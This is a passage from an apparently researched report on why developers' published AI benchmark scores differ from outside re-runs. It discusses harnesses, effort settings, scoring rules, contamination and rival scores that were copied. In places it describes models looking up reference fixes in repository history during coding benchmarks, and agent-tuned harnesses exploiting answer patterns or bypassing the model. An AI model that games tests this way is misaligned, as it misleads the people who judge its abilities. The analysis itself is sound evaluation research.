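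Türkoğlu's list of individual reports marks 20 of the 32 developers outside the group of 8 as mixed, presumably because they re-ran some rival models and not others. Of the 40 reports, 22 copied scores, 7 didn't, and 11 gave too little information to tell. Readers of those 11 can't know whether the models in a table were tested under the same conditions.

Practice may be improving. Four of the 12 reports from 2025 and 2026 re-ran all the rivals, compared with four of the 28 earlier ones. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, and the sample omits designs with no linked paper and closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

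Copying a rival's published score may produce a tougher comparison than running a new test, because the score probably comes from settings that suit the rival. The comparison is unfair when the rival was tested under harder conditions, as when OpenAI set GPT-4o's step-by-step MMLU score beside scores from models that hadn't reasoned step by step. Re-running every model gives them all the same conditions, but a harness built for one model may still hold back another, and the developer has little incentive to fix problems that lower a rival's score. Third-party tests avoid that conflict of interest, but only a fifth of the reports included one.

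The figure for training runs matters less here. Training a model twice shows how much its quality depends on luck, which is important for judging whether a new training method works. Someone deciding whether to use the finished model needs to know how good that particular model is, and repeated tests are enough to show this.

Readers of copied scores need to know the conditions of the original test, but often can't find them. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, they found results from only one party, often an outside evaluator rather than the developer. The share of pairs with only a developer's result was 15.1% for benchmarks of agents, which carry out tasks with tools, and 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

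Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 combinations. They checked each record for basic settings such as maximum answer length and temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The outside evaluators' records included 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' records included none.

Developers probably disclose more than the zero suggests, because the database can lack a setting that the developer has published. OpenAI's o3 announcement, for instance, gives the reasoning effort and, in a footnote, the maximum amount of text the model could take in during SWE-bench. But a reader who sees o3's score copied into a rival's table would have to go back to that footnote to find that limit.

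## Independent re-runs of developers' published scores

The most direct way to check a published score is to run the same benchmark on the same model. Outside testers have done this for only a small share of published scores. When they did, they often got nearly the same result as the developer.

### Scores that held up

The best evidence against a general distrust of developers comes from Epoch AI, which compared eight published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Epoch used the best model from each developer that it had tested itself.

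| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
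| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch divided the difference between the two scores by its standard error. For GPT-5 this gives 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55. If the difference were due only to chance, one at least that large would occur about 59% of the time. The smallest p-value for any of the models was 0.32, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

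All eight differences are below 3 points, but six favour the developer. Mistral had published no GPQA score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that the company had endorsed. Developers reported the other seven scores themselves, and six of those are higher than Epoch's. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. The seven scores average 1.1 points above Epoch's, so there may be a slight upward bias.

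Epoch's test could easily miss a bias of that size. A difference had to reach 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1 to count as significant. With a typical standard error of 2.7 points, the test would detect a true inflation of 3 points only about one time in five.

The standard errors are also too large for comparing Epoch's scores with the developers'. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which would leave at most 0.6 points of run-to-run noise in GPT-5's score. The rest of its 2.2-point standard error must come from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. But the developers presumably used the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a difference between their scores and Epoch's. The developers' scores also contain run-to-run noise, which could be as much as 2.6 points for a single run of GPT-5. The right standard error therefore depends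 on how many runs each developer averaged, which Epoch's test doesn't account for.

Epoch AI found a much larger gap for a model outside the comparison. The notes to its benchmarking hub say that Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, but it couldn't trace the cause because testers often don't report their prompt or temperature. The comparison left this model out because it included only one per developer, and Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4.1.

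Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, built diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text out of order instead of writing from left to right. Before comparing their models with four rivals, they checked their own software by re-scoring the rivals on six tests of knowledge, maths and programming and comparing 18 results with the published ones. The new scores differed from the published ones by a median of about 2 points. Twelve were lower, five were higher and one was the same.

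Two of the 18 scores fell by more than 13 points. Dream-7B dropped from 57.9% to 44.5% on HumanEval, a programming test. Its developers had used a different way of generating text and a separate program to clean up the answers before grading. Dream-Coder-7B dropped from 75.9% to 62.4% on MBPP, another programming test. Its developers had used a version with 378 problems, while Xue and colleagues used one with 500. Neither gap is good evidence of inflation, because the developers' test conditions differed from those in the re-run.

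The smaller differences are also hard to interpret. CoDA, one of the rivals, scored 1.4 points below its published result on MBPP, but 1.8 points above it when Xue and colleagues changed only the markers around the code in the prompt. Unlike CoDA's developers, Xue and colleagues had an incentive to report low scores for the rivals, because these would make their own models look better. They also used the same rules for every model instead of each developer's recommended settings, which is fair for a ranking but may lower some models' scores.

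### The gap for o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known failure to reproduce a developer's score involves OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished maths problems that Epoch AI built with OpenAI funding. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25%. Earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that it scored about 10% on Epoch's own test.

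Chance can't explain the 15-point gap. OpenAI's score came from 180 problems and Epoch's from 290, so their standard errors were about 3.2 and 1.8 points respectively. The gap is about four times the standard error of the difference. But the two tests differed in at least four ways, any of which could have contributed to the gap.

One possible cause of the gap is the amount of computing the model used on each problem. The higher score made the headlines, but OpenAI's December results also included a lower one, which matched the score Epoch later measured, according to a news report on BusinessGhana. Extra computing is therefore a likely cause of much of the gap, although OpenAI may have changed other settings between its two figures.

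The harness may also have raised the score. Epoch suggested that OpenAI had used a more powerful one internally, but couldn't see it, so its effect is unknown.

The effect of the change in the problem set is easier to bound. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If Epoch's 290 problems included all of the original 180, and o3 solved the same 45 but none of the 110 new ones, it would score 45/290, or 15.5%. So if the larger set did contain the smaller one, the new problems can't account for the whole drop to 10%.

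Finally, the model had changed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use and that its results might differ from those of the December version, according to Candid.Technology. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, also compared the two versions and found that the released o3 did significantly worse.

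A similar gap had already appeared for a smaller model, o3-mini. The blog post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI reported 32% on the first attempt with a Python tool, while Epoch got 11%. In OpenAI's results, o3-mini scored 28% on the hardest group of problems, close to its overall score, whereas Epoch found that at medium effort it did much better on the easiest group than on the others. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, explained in a comment that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than users could. OpenAI's 32% may well be accurate for that setup, which its customers couldn't use.

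The o3 announcement could also have misled people choosing between OpenAI's models. In Epoch's April results, the cheaper o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%, and o3-mini also beat o3. A customer who picked o3 for maths because of the 25% score would have picked the weakest of the three on this test.

### Scores from a model that nobody can get

Epoch could at least test the version of o3 that OpenAI sold, but outside testers can't check the rating of the Llama 4 version that ranked second on Chatbot Arena, because Meta didn't release that version.

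Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted its scores by publishing results from an internal version, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Yann LeCun later said the results were "fudged", which is hard to reconcile with that denial. Whatever Meta intended, the rating did not show how well the model that people could download performed.

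The mismatch didn't affect all of Meta's scores equally. On GPQA Diamond, Meta's published score for Llama 4 Maverick was only 2.8 points above Epoch's, though this was the largest gap in a developer's favour among the eight models. A developer also has much less to gain from using a chatty version of the model on a multiple-choice science test than in a contest for users' votes.

### Re-runs with and without the developer's harness

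GPQA Diamond is easy to reproduce because the model only has to pick an answer. On programming benchmarks, the model works through a harness, and outside testers often use a different one from the developer's. Brand and Denain report that DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Epoch's tools, whereas DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a harness called Agentless. They also found that some models often failed to operate Epoch's tools, and that these failures counted as failed tasks. The gap of almost 25 points therefore doesn't measure how much DeepSeek overstated its result.

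A better check is to run the model in both harnesses, as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, did for three OpenAI models in 2026. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* covers the 731 public tasks in that benchmark, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. CAIS tested every model in Terminus-2, a plain harness that offers only a command line, and OpenAI's models in Codex, the company's own programming tool, as well.

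| Model | Developer's score | CAIS, in Codex | CAIS, in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 50.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 52.1 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | not tested | 56.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | not tested | 51.4 |

OpenAI's scores were 12.8 points above CAIS's on average in the plain harness, but only 2.3 points above in Codex, so using the developer's tool removed about four-fifths of the gap. Cheating may explain some of the remainder. CAIS found that models could look up the human repair in a project's history or on the internet, so it hid the history and blocked access to GitHub. OpenAI's scores could be higher if its runs left either route open, but CAIS doesn't say whether they did.

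Which company came first also depended on the harness. GPT-5.4 was 4.3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 by the developers' own figures, but 6.2 points behind in Terminus-2. OpenAI's score is roughly right for someone who plans to use GPT-5.4 in Codex, but users of other tools should expect lower scores.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a similar case. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5, according to R&D World (2026), while the benchmark's maintainers measured 81% and Anthropic measured 83%. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its figure alone would be weak evidence, but it was slightly higher than the maintainers'. The agreement between the two outside results suggests that the gap of 5 to 7 points comes from OpenAI's settings and not from chance.

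The largest harness effect in these re-runs comes from a single tester, ARC Prize. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that a model must learn to play without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of 62.7% in its standard harness and 99.9% in another that uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

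OpenAI's launch post gave Astra's score as 99.99%. ARC Prize reproduced that score with one harness but got a result 37 points lower with the standard harness. It regards the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies' models and the other as a measure of what Astra can do with its developer's tools, and it now publishes both scores with labels. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after that harness gave an earlier model low scores.

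### Published scores that change

Outside testers also need a stable published score to compare with their own. Forlini used archived copies of the Astra launch post from September 2026 to show that OpenAI changed several scores within hours of publishing it. Astra's rate of made-up answers on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest part of FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%.

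The changes to Fable 5.1's score look smaller when counted in problems. This part of FrontierMath has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The three percentages correspond to 36, 32 and 34 of the 41 private problems. But the drop from 36 to 32 briefly widened Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 from 4 problems to 8.

OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of what the available models could do. Some of the changes favoured its rival Anthropic, two of whose models gained between 1 and 2 points on a health benchmark. OpenAI also said it was considering reversing an increase for its own GPT-5.6 Sol, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

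OpenAI seems to have raised one score by choosing among effort settings. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists and 99.99% in the published launch post. In ARC Prize's runs with the more favourable harness, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at the lower "high" setting. The launch post says that its scores are the highest at any effort setting, so OpenAI probably replaced the maximum-effort score with the "high" one. ARC Prize's six settings averaged 98.3% in that harness, so the best was 1.6 points above the average.

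Outsiders can't re-run the tests behind some published scores. The test of made-up answers belongs to OpenAI, and the researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of questions. Good agreement on GPQA Diamond is therefore weak evidence that scores on a company's private tests are accurate, because the developer has more freedom on those tests and nobody else can check the result. The large gaps aren't representative either, since journalists are more likely to write about a score that falls from 25% to 10% than about one that holds up.

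### Reproducible scores on faulty tests

Even a perfect match between two runs shows only that the score is reproducible, because any mistakes in the shared tasks affect both runs. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark. The dispute over o3 had concerned an earlier version of these problems, so closer agreement between OpenAI and Epoch in 2025 would have settled what o3 scored on that version, but not how good it was at maths.

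A re-run also does not correct for contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer will give it to any tester. Leaked answers could therefore inflate Vals AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified as well as the developers' own.

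## Experiments that change the harness or the scoring rule

When an outside tester and the developer get different scores, their tests usually differ in several settings. Experiments that keep the model fixed and change one part of the test can show how much that part affects the score.

### Harness, prompt and interface

Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model. These are the largest differences Epoch saw, so a typical change of harness probably has a smaller effect.

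Chance alone can also move these scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. A single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain Epoch's largest differences, but it could easily explain a gain of 2 or 3 points from a new harness in one run.

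Prompts matter less on simple tests. Epoch tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeating the test with identical settings gave a similar spread. A developer that published only the best of these results would still report an inflated score because of the winner's curse.

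The programming interface that a harness uses to send requests to a model can have a larger effect. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the Chat Completions format that most companies support. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies want customers to use their own interfaces, and a 23-point difference is unusually large.

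OpenAI raised its model GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two things in the benchmark's standard harness. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them. With these changes, the model also wrote about a sixth as much text.

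Harness and reasoning effort can also interact. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games at six effort settings, in both the standard harness and the one that preserves reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
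| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting changes the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by only about 3 in the other, where scores are already close to the maximum. Readers therefore can't correct a score by applying one fixed adjustment for the harness and another for the effort setting.

### Computing resources

A programming agent works inside a container, an isolated workspace with limited memory and processing power. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* examined how much those limits affect scores. Anthropic had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 results didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Its system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

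Anthropic ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Removing the limit raised the score by 6 points (p < 0.01).

Between the strict limit and three times the recommended resources, container errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above three times, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the extra resources let the model use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of software packages. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the container crashes before the model has written any of its solution.

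The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that quintupling the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads under 3 points on such benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. This advice seems reasonable for Terminal-Bench, although Anthropic tested models other than Claude less rigorously.

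Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, its maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose limits that don't affect the scores. They also gave every task eight hours, which the leading models rarely use up. Their version numbers now show when an old score is out of date. A change to the first number means testers must rerun the models, and a change to the second means they only need to regrade the saved answers.

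### Settings that break a test

Some settings stop a model from giving a readable answer. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used ten models to examine eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They reconstructed each benchmark's procedure from its paper and code, then changed individual settings where they could.

One benchmark, SecEval, limited answers to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The grading program then searched the error messages for answer letters and found enough accidental matches to score GPT-5.4 at 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

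Another benchmark, RedSage-Bench, stopped a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes a line break while still reasoning, so it never reached an answer. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before grading raised its score by 85.9 points.

A grading rule can also greatly inflate a score. On one task in CTI-Bench, the official scoring program ignored answers it couldn't read. It could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct, so the model scored 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would have given 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of Gemma-4, which scored 70.9% once Berriche and colleagues standardised the settings.

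These are extreme cases. Changing the program that extracts the answer from a model's output moved one score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the affected models was 1.3 points. Even so, when Berriche and colleagues applied their standard settings, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Other settings are also defensible, so these shifts show that the rankings are sensitive to the settings but don't establish which ranking is right.

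A developer would immediately notice if its own model scored 0.3%, but would be much less likely to notice a fault that lowered a rival's score by 5 points.

### Tuning a harness to the test

Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each model solves 300 of a benchmark's 500 tasks in a plain harness. Engineers at one company read through their model's 200 failures. In 20, the model wrote its edit in a format the harness rejected. In another 15 it ran out of time, and in 10 it misunderstood a phrase that this benchmark often uses.

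The engineers make the harness accept the format, extend the time limit and add a line to the prompt explaining the phrase. When they rerun the test, the model also solves those 45 tasks, and its score rises from 60% to 69%. The rival's model may have just as many such failures, but nobody has examined them, so its score stays at 60%.

This tuning is unblinded because the engineers know whose model they are testing and see each result before deciding whether to keep working. The 9-point lead comes entirely from the unequal effort, since the models are equally good. The engineers haven't cheated, and anyone with their harness could reproduce the 69%.

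The work may still be legitimate elicitation. Customers who use the same harness will benefit from the format fix and the longer time limit, so 67% could be a fair forecast for them. Explaining the benchmark's phrase adds another 2 points to the test score but won't help customers in their own work.

OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 followed the same steps. The company saw a low score, studied the failed games, changed the harness and ran the test again. It argues that this was fair because ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, already use both settings. Neither setting contains information about the games, and ARC Prize later found a large gain for Astra on games it had kept private. This is good evidence that OpenAI improved the harness generally and didn't just fit it to the public games.

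But even a fair measure of one model can mislead when it is compared with another model's score from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but the reports had overstated its lead by 37 points. Developers can make the same mistake when they copy rivals' scores into their tables.

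Outsiders often can't tell how much tuning a company did. The researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation for late changes. He said the model version, harness and grading are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

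To limit tuning on its private games, ARC Prize tells developers in its official testing policy not to treat its evaluations as a development tool or expect repeated rounds of feedback.

### How much of a tuned gain survives

Researchers have studied this question by having an AI agent tune the harness in place of an engineer. The agent reads the failures, rewrites the harness and reruns the test, while the model being tested stays the same.

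Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided the resulting gains into those from extra computing, overfitting and general improvement. To measure the effect of extra computing, they gave the original harness as much computing as the tuned one used and recorded how far its score rose. To measure overfitting, they disabled every shortcut they could find in the tuned harness and recorded how far its score fell. The remainder is an upper limit on general improvement, because they may have missed some shortcuts.

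Of the 25 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning method tested, 21 showed a statistically significant gain on the tasks used for tuning. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%.

Some of the shortcuts were obvious. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice maths test, one option often states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 tuning questions and was correct every time. All three tuning methods found the pattern. One of them raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 48.6 points, and Ding and colleagues attributed the whole gain to overfitting.

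On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the agent wrote a 503-line program for a small Qwen model. The program solved every tuning task without calling the model. A human engineer would presumably reject such a harness, so 54% is probably too high an estimate for developers' own harnesses. Results were also better on programming, where Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts in four of the five significant gains on SWE-bench Verified. But in two of those four, the tuned harness did worse than the original on new tasks, so even a gain without an obvious shortcut may not carry over.

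Testing on new tasks is the usual safeguard against overfitting. Excluding ALFWorld, the gain was smaller on new tasks in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in 8 of them. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a study of how well AI models tune harnesses, 115 of 162 tuning runs ended with a test score below the best score seen during tuning. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, although the tuning and test tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

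*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports more encouraging results from tuning a harness on three tasks about optimising computer systems. Four rounds of tuning raised the average score on those tasks by 0.12. The tuned harness also raised scores by 0.06 on other tasks of this type and by 0.03 with a different model, but it didn't clearly help on unrelated kinds of task. With only three tuning tasks, these figures are a rough guide at best.

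Human designers have had similarly uneven results. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its games, then tried the harnesses on other public games that the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one of these unseen games but stayed at 0% on another. The harness carried over to some new games but not all, so either result alone would be misleading.

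New tasks don't reveal every shortcut, because they may have the same flaw as the old ones. On new LiveMath questions, the smallest Qwen model with its tuned harness correctly answered all 53 that contained the telltale option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score of about 60% is therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

A harness can also come to depend on how a benchmark presents its tasks. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, tuned a harness for SWE-Bench Pro and tested it on 21 held-out tasks, where it scored 8.57 percentage points above the original harness. When they changed only the formatting of the bug reports and the order in which tools returned information, the gain shrank to 3.81 points. The percentages are consistent with five attempts per task, which would make the lost gain five successes out of 105. That could be chance, but changing the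 format is an easy way to look for a weakness that new tasks of the same kind would not reveal.

### Several attempts at each task

The scoring rule can change a result as much as the harness can. Suppose model A has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 20% chance in the other half, while model B has a 50% chance on every task. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a task with probability p succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and every time with probability p^k.

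On a single attempt, A scores (0.9 + 0.2) / 2, or 55%. Its pass@4 is the average of 1 − 0.1⁴ and 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 80%. If it must succeed on all four attempts, its score is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.2⁴, or about 33%.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 55% | 50% |
| At least one success in four (pass@4) | 80% | 94% |
| Success on all four attempts | 33% | 6% |
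| Most common of five answers, if all wrong answers agree | 52% | 50% |
| Most common of five answers, if all wrong answers differ | 67% | 84% |

Depending on the scoring rule, a developer could truthfully report 33%, 55% or 80% for model A. Which model scores higher also depends on the rule, since B is well ahead on pass@4 but far behind when every attempt must succeed.

The appropriate scoring rule depends on the use. Pass@4 makes sense for someone who can check answers easily, such as a mathematician with a program that verifies proofs. Someone who leaves an agent to handle payments unsupervised needs it to succeed every time.

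The last two rows of the table show majority voting, in which the harness collects several answers and submits the most common one. If the model tends to make the same mistake, voting makes the harness more likely to submit that mistake on hard tasks, and A's score falls slightly. If its mistakes are all different, a correct answer that comes up only twice will win. A developer may call the result pass@1 even though the model has made five attempts.

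The label can be misleading in research too. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic tuning with making five attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The three models tested averaged 67.6% on a single attempt. When the benchmark's own tests were used to pick a successful attempt out of five, the average rose to 82.0%, which the paper reports as both pass@1 and pass@5. Users rarely have a finished set of tests they can use to choose an answer.

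Without those tests, the models had to choose among their own five attempts. This still raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, whereas automatic tuning lowered it to 67.4%. Researchers who credit a tuned harness with a gain should therefore check whether extra attempts would have achieved as much. Tuning did better in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, adapting the harness to each game beat repeated attempts by 80% for the same computing budget.

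Tuning a harness for one attempt can make it worse when the model gets several. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tests a tuned harness for the small model GPT-OSS-20B on three new text-classification tasks. On two of them, the tuned harness was slightly better than the original with one attempt but worse with two. With 64 attempts, it was 6 to 11 points worse on all three. The original harness shuffled the examples it showed the model, which probably made the model's attempts more varied.

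Requiring a model to answer correctly on every try lowers its score, even if the model is very reliable. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try will get the same question right five times in a row only about 86% of the time.

### Guessing without a penalty

Most benchmarks give a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it. If a model knows 60% of the answers on a test with four options per question, guessing the rest will raise its expected score to 70%. A developer can encourage guessing by adding a line to the prompt that tells the model always to choose an option.

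Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that this scoring rule encourages developers to build models that make up facts. Its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer doesn't change the net score, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess has a better than even chance of being right.

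The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. According to TNW, the rate was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the model it replaced. Artificial Analysis reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 51%. It gives wrong answers to 51% of the remaining 40%, or 20.4% of all questions, so its net score is 39.6. Another model answers 55% correctly but has a hallucination rate of 4%. It gives wrong answers to 1.8% of all questions, so its net score is 53.2.

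A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 8%. The firm also notes that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in programming, where the user can run the code to see if it works.

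## Comparisons with unseen questions and signs of contamination

Even with a plain harness and one attempt per task, a developer can report an inflated score, because the model's training data may contain the questions. Testers look for this contamination mainly by writing new questions that match the old ones in difficulty, using questions that appeared after the developer collected the training data, or trying to get the model to reproduce the test from memory.

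### How test material gets into training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text and code, including many benchmarks and their answers. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) warns that a benchmark can become partly contaminated within a few months of its creation.

A model can also learn an answer without training on a copy of the benchmark. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the bug report doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning on the task that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. That fact is in Django's public release notes.

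Many developers search their training data for long runs of words that also appear in a benchmark, but the result can depend on the length they choose. *HRM-Text* (2026) looked for shared runs of 13 and 20 tokens in the training data of two small models, then tested whether the overlap had raised their scores. The larger model showed a significant effect on the reading test DROP with 13 tokens but not with 20. The paper concludes that contamination is unlikely to explain its results, which is plausible, since one significant result among so many tests could be chance. But a search for only 20-token runs would have found no significant effect. This kind of search also misses reworded questions.

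### How much leaked questions can add to a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of contamination by training small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped towards the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to the near-zero level of the uncontaminated models, because the contaminated models had memorised the answers and learned no mathematics they could use elsewhere.

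For the largest of these models, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than a developer would include by accident. Training on additional fresh text also weakened the effect. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest in the experiment was tiny by current standards.

Fewer copies may be enough late in training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model further trained on about 14,000 examples, including three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples. The gain was 18 points on AIME 2025 but zero on another mathematics competition, AMC 2023. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), intensive contamination raised accuracy by between 1.9% and 78.7%, depending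 on the model and benchmark. Because the effect varies so much, readers can't subtract a standard amount for contamination.

### New test sets for image classifiers

Researchers worried about overused test sets well before today's language models. By 2019, developers of image classifiers had been competing on the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years. They might have overfitted, meaning they made choices that raised scores on those photographs but not on others.

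Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed ImageNet's original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures. Every model scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

The rankings hardly changed, however. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and moved from first place to third. AlexNet, a model from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

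Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts:

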